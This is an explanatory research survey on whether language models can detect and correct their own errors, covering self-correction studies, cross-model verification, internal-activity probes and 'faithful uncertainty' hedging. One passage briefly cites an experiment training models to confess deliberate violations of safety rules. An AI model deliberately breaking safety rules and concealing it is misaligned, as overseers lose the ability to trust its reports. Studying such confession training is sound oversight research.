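Huang and colleagues found that 2023 models were poor at checking their own reasoning. When GPT-4 reviewed its answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used an answer key to stop it from revising correct answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found that many reports of successful self-correction had relied on such an answer key or started from a poor first prompt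 that was easy to improve on.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by having 15 models check one another's solutions. On math problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

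In that comparison the checker stayed the same, but a stronger model is usually a better checker too. Zhou and colleagues found that checking improved almost linearly with a model's own problem-solving ability on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which makes them least reliable on the problems where the user most needs them. When a checker wrongly rejected a right solution to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time.

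Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, uses the name Error Depth Hypothesis for the idea that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The supporting evidence is weak. On school mathematics, a DeepSeek model corrected 5 of its 30 errors, while the much less accurate GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168. With so few errors, the difference could be chance. Stronger models also weren't consistently better or worse at detecting their errors. DeepSeek recognised 57% of its errors, GPT-3.5 82% and Claude 3 Haiku 10%. These rates cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

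### What checking adds to answering

If a model's confidence came only from the signal that chose its answer, the model would always rate that answer above the alternatives and could never conclude that it was wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses any other signal when it checks its answers. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, always giving its most probable answer, and got 75.5% right. When shown its answers again, it endorsed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors.

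Stated confidence predicted which wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.74), but token probabilities did not (AUROC 0.48). When the model then answered a second time, its accuracy rose to 79.2%. Random resampling can't explain the gain, because the first answer was already the model's most probable one. When checking its answers, the model must have used information that it hadn't used to produce them.

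Other results from the same experiment support the remaining-errors argument. The model's sensitivity to its own errors, measured as $d'$, was 1.67, compared with 2.57 for plausible wrong answers that the researchers supplied and 5.08 for supplied answers unrelated to the question. Some of this difference may come from questions to which the model knew the answer. When the model changed an answer, the new one was right only about 28% to 40% of the time, so it couldn't correct many of the errors it could detect.

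Models can also detect a mistake too late to prevent it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained only on correct solutions to school mathematics problems. Its typical mistake was to start calculating a quantity before it had the numbers it needed. In about 60% of these cases, once the model had written the name of the quantity, its internal activity showed that the calculation was impossible. But a model that writes one token at a time can't erase what it has written, so it can only correct the mistake later in its reasoning, if it has learned to do so.

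### Whether better probes could find more

Yona and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, that models encode much more about truth than current methods extract. Researchers look for this information with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Kumaran and colleagues trained one on the activity at the token just after the answer. Among wrong answers, it predicted which Gemma would reject with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of token probability and stated confidence. This shows that the model's later judgement is largely determined by that point, but not that the judgement is correct. A similar probe predicted which changed answers would be right with an AUROC of only 0.61, though the other measures couldn't predict this at all.

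Probes that predict whether an answer is correct usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does, but still far from perfectly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites AUROC values of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on questions where the stated confidence of small models was near chance. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a measure based on the internal activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.69, compared with 0.58 for token probability.

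The results also vary greatly by subject. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained detectors that read only a few of Gemma 3 4B's neurons. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on a set of open-ended general questions.

Yona and colleagues take the poor transfer of probes between subjects as a sign that models often lack information about whether their answers are correct. But probes could also transfer poorly because a model encodes correctness differently in each subject. They also cite an experiment that trained models to confess their misbehaviour. The models learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules but not factual errors. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent internally.

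The survey by Liu and colleagues cites evidence that models make some errors with high certainty, across many models and tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that a model making something up knows that its best guess is probably wrong. This may well be true of an invented birthday, but confident errors are the hardest case for this view. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) confirmed that agreement among samples can't identify errors that a model repeats consistently.

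Tan and colleagues found that probes of a model's internal activity can detect some of its self-consistent errors, and that they detect more when they also use a second model's activity. With both models, AUROC on these errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and to between 0.79 and 0.88 when the datasets differed. For errors by Qwen2.5-7B, probes that used only Llama 3.1 70B's activity did better (0.87) than probes that used only Qwen's own (0.83).

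These errors are therefore easier to detect with a second model than with the first model's probes alone. The extra information came from the second model, so this isn't evidence of hidden knowledge in the first. Even a model with 3 billion parameters helped a little, so greater knowledge isn't the whole explanation. A second model also helps because it makes different mistakes.

### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

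Yona and colleagues prefer honest hedges to abstaining, because abstaining withholds so many right answers. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. If it hedges them all instead of abstaining, the reader gets the 60 right answers along with 40 errors that carry the same warning. Yona and colleagues would call an error a "hallucination" only if the model states it confidently.

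They call the goal faithful uncertainty, meaning that the model's wording should match its internal confidence. For each claim $i$, the internal confidence $c_i$ is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it. The decisiveness $d_i$ is the probability a reader would give the claim based on the wording alone, which another language model estimates. For a response with $n$ claims,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|d_i-c_i|.$$

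If six of ten samples say "Tuesday" and the rest contradict it, the model's confidence is 0.6. A plain "Tuesday" that readers take as 95% certain scores 0.65, while "probably Tuesday", taken as 70% certain, scores 0.9 because it is closer to the model's confidence. A model that is nearly always confident could score well by always sounding sure, so researchers give each confidence level equal weight when they average the scores. An average of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to confidence, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

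Yona and colleagues consider this goal more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model's hedges only have to match its internal state, which developers can measure without an answer key. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models towards this goal with a method meant to let developers adapt the hedges to different cultural norms.

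Faithful wording doesn't improve discrimination, however, because hedges that match a model's internal confidence can't rank answers any better than that confidence does. Flat could be perfectly faithful by attaching the same "60%" to every answer. A reader who can accept errors on only 5% of questions would still have to ignore as many right answers as the model would have withheld by abstaining. But hedging lets each reader choose a threshold and check the doubtful answers, whereas abstention sets one threshold for everyone. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has to sound certain to be faithful. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will fix them.

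Training can also make a model more faithful by making its internal confidence less useful. If rewarding only correctness leads a model to give the same answer in every sample, stating that answer without hedging is perfectly faithful, even if such answers are right only 60% of the time. The proposal therefore depends on keeping internal confidence informative during post-training, which Yona and colleagues list as an open problem.

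Training a model to hedge appropriately is also difficult. Fine-tuning examples are fixed, but what a model knows changes during training, so an example may train it to say "I don't know" about a fact it has since learned. The model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, without using its internal state. And readers can't tell from a single level of doubt whether the question was ambiguous or the model lacked the fact, though they would respond differently to each.

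Access to search doesn't remove these problems, because a model still has to judge when its own knowledge is enough and how far to trust what it finds. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that current search agents look up far more than they need to. Tests that score only the final answer don't penalise this, so the researchers recommend also penalising agents that search for facts they already know or accept sources that contradict those facts.
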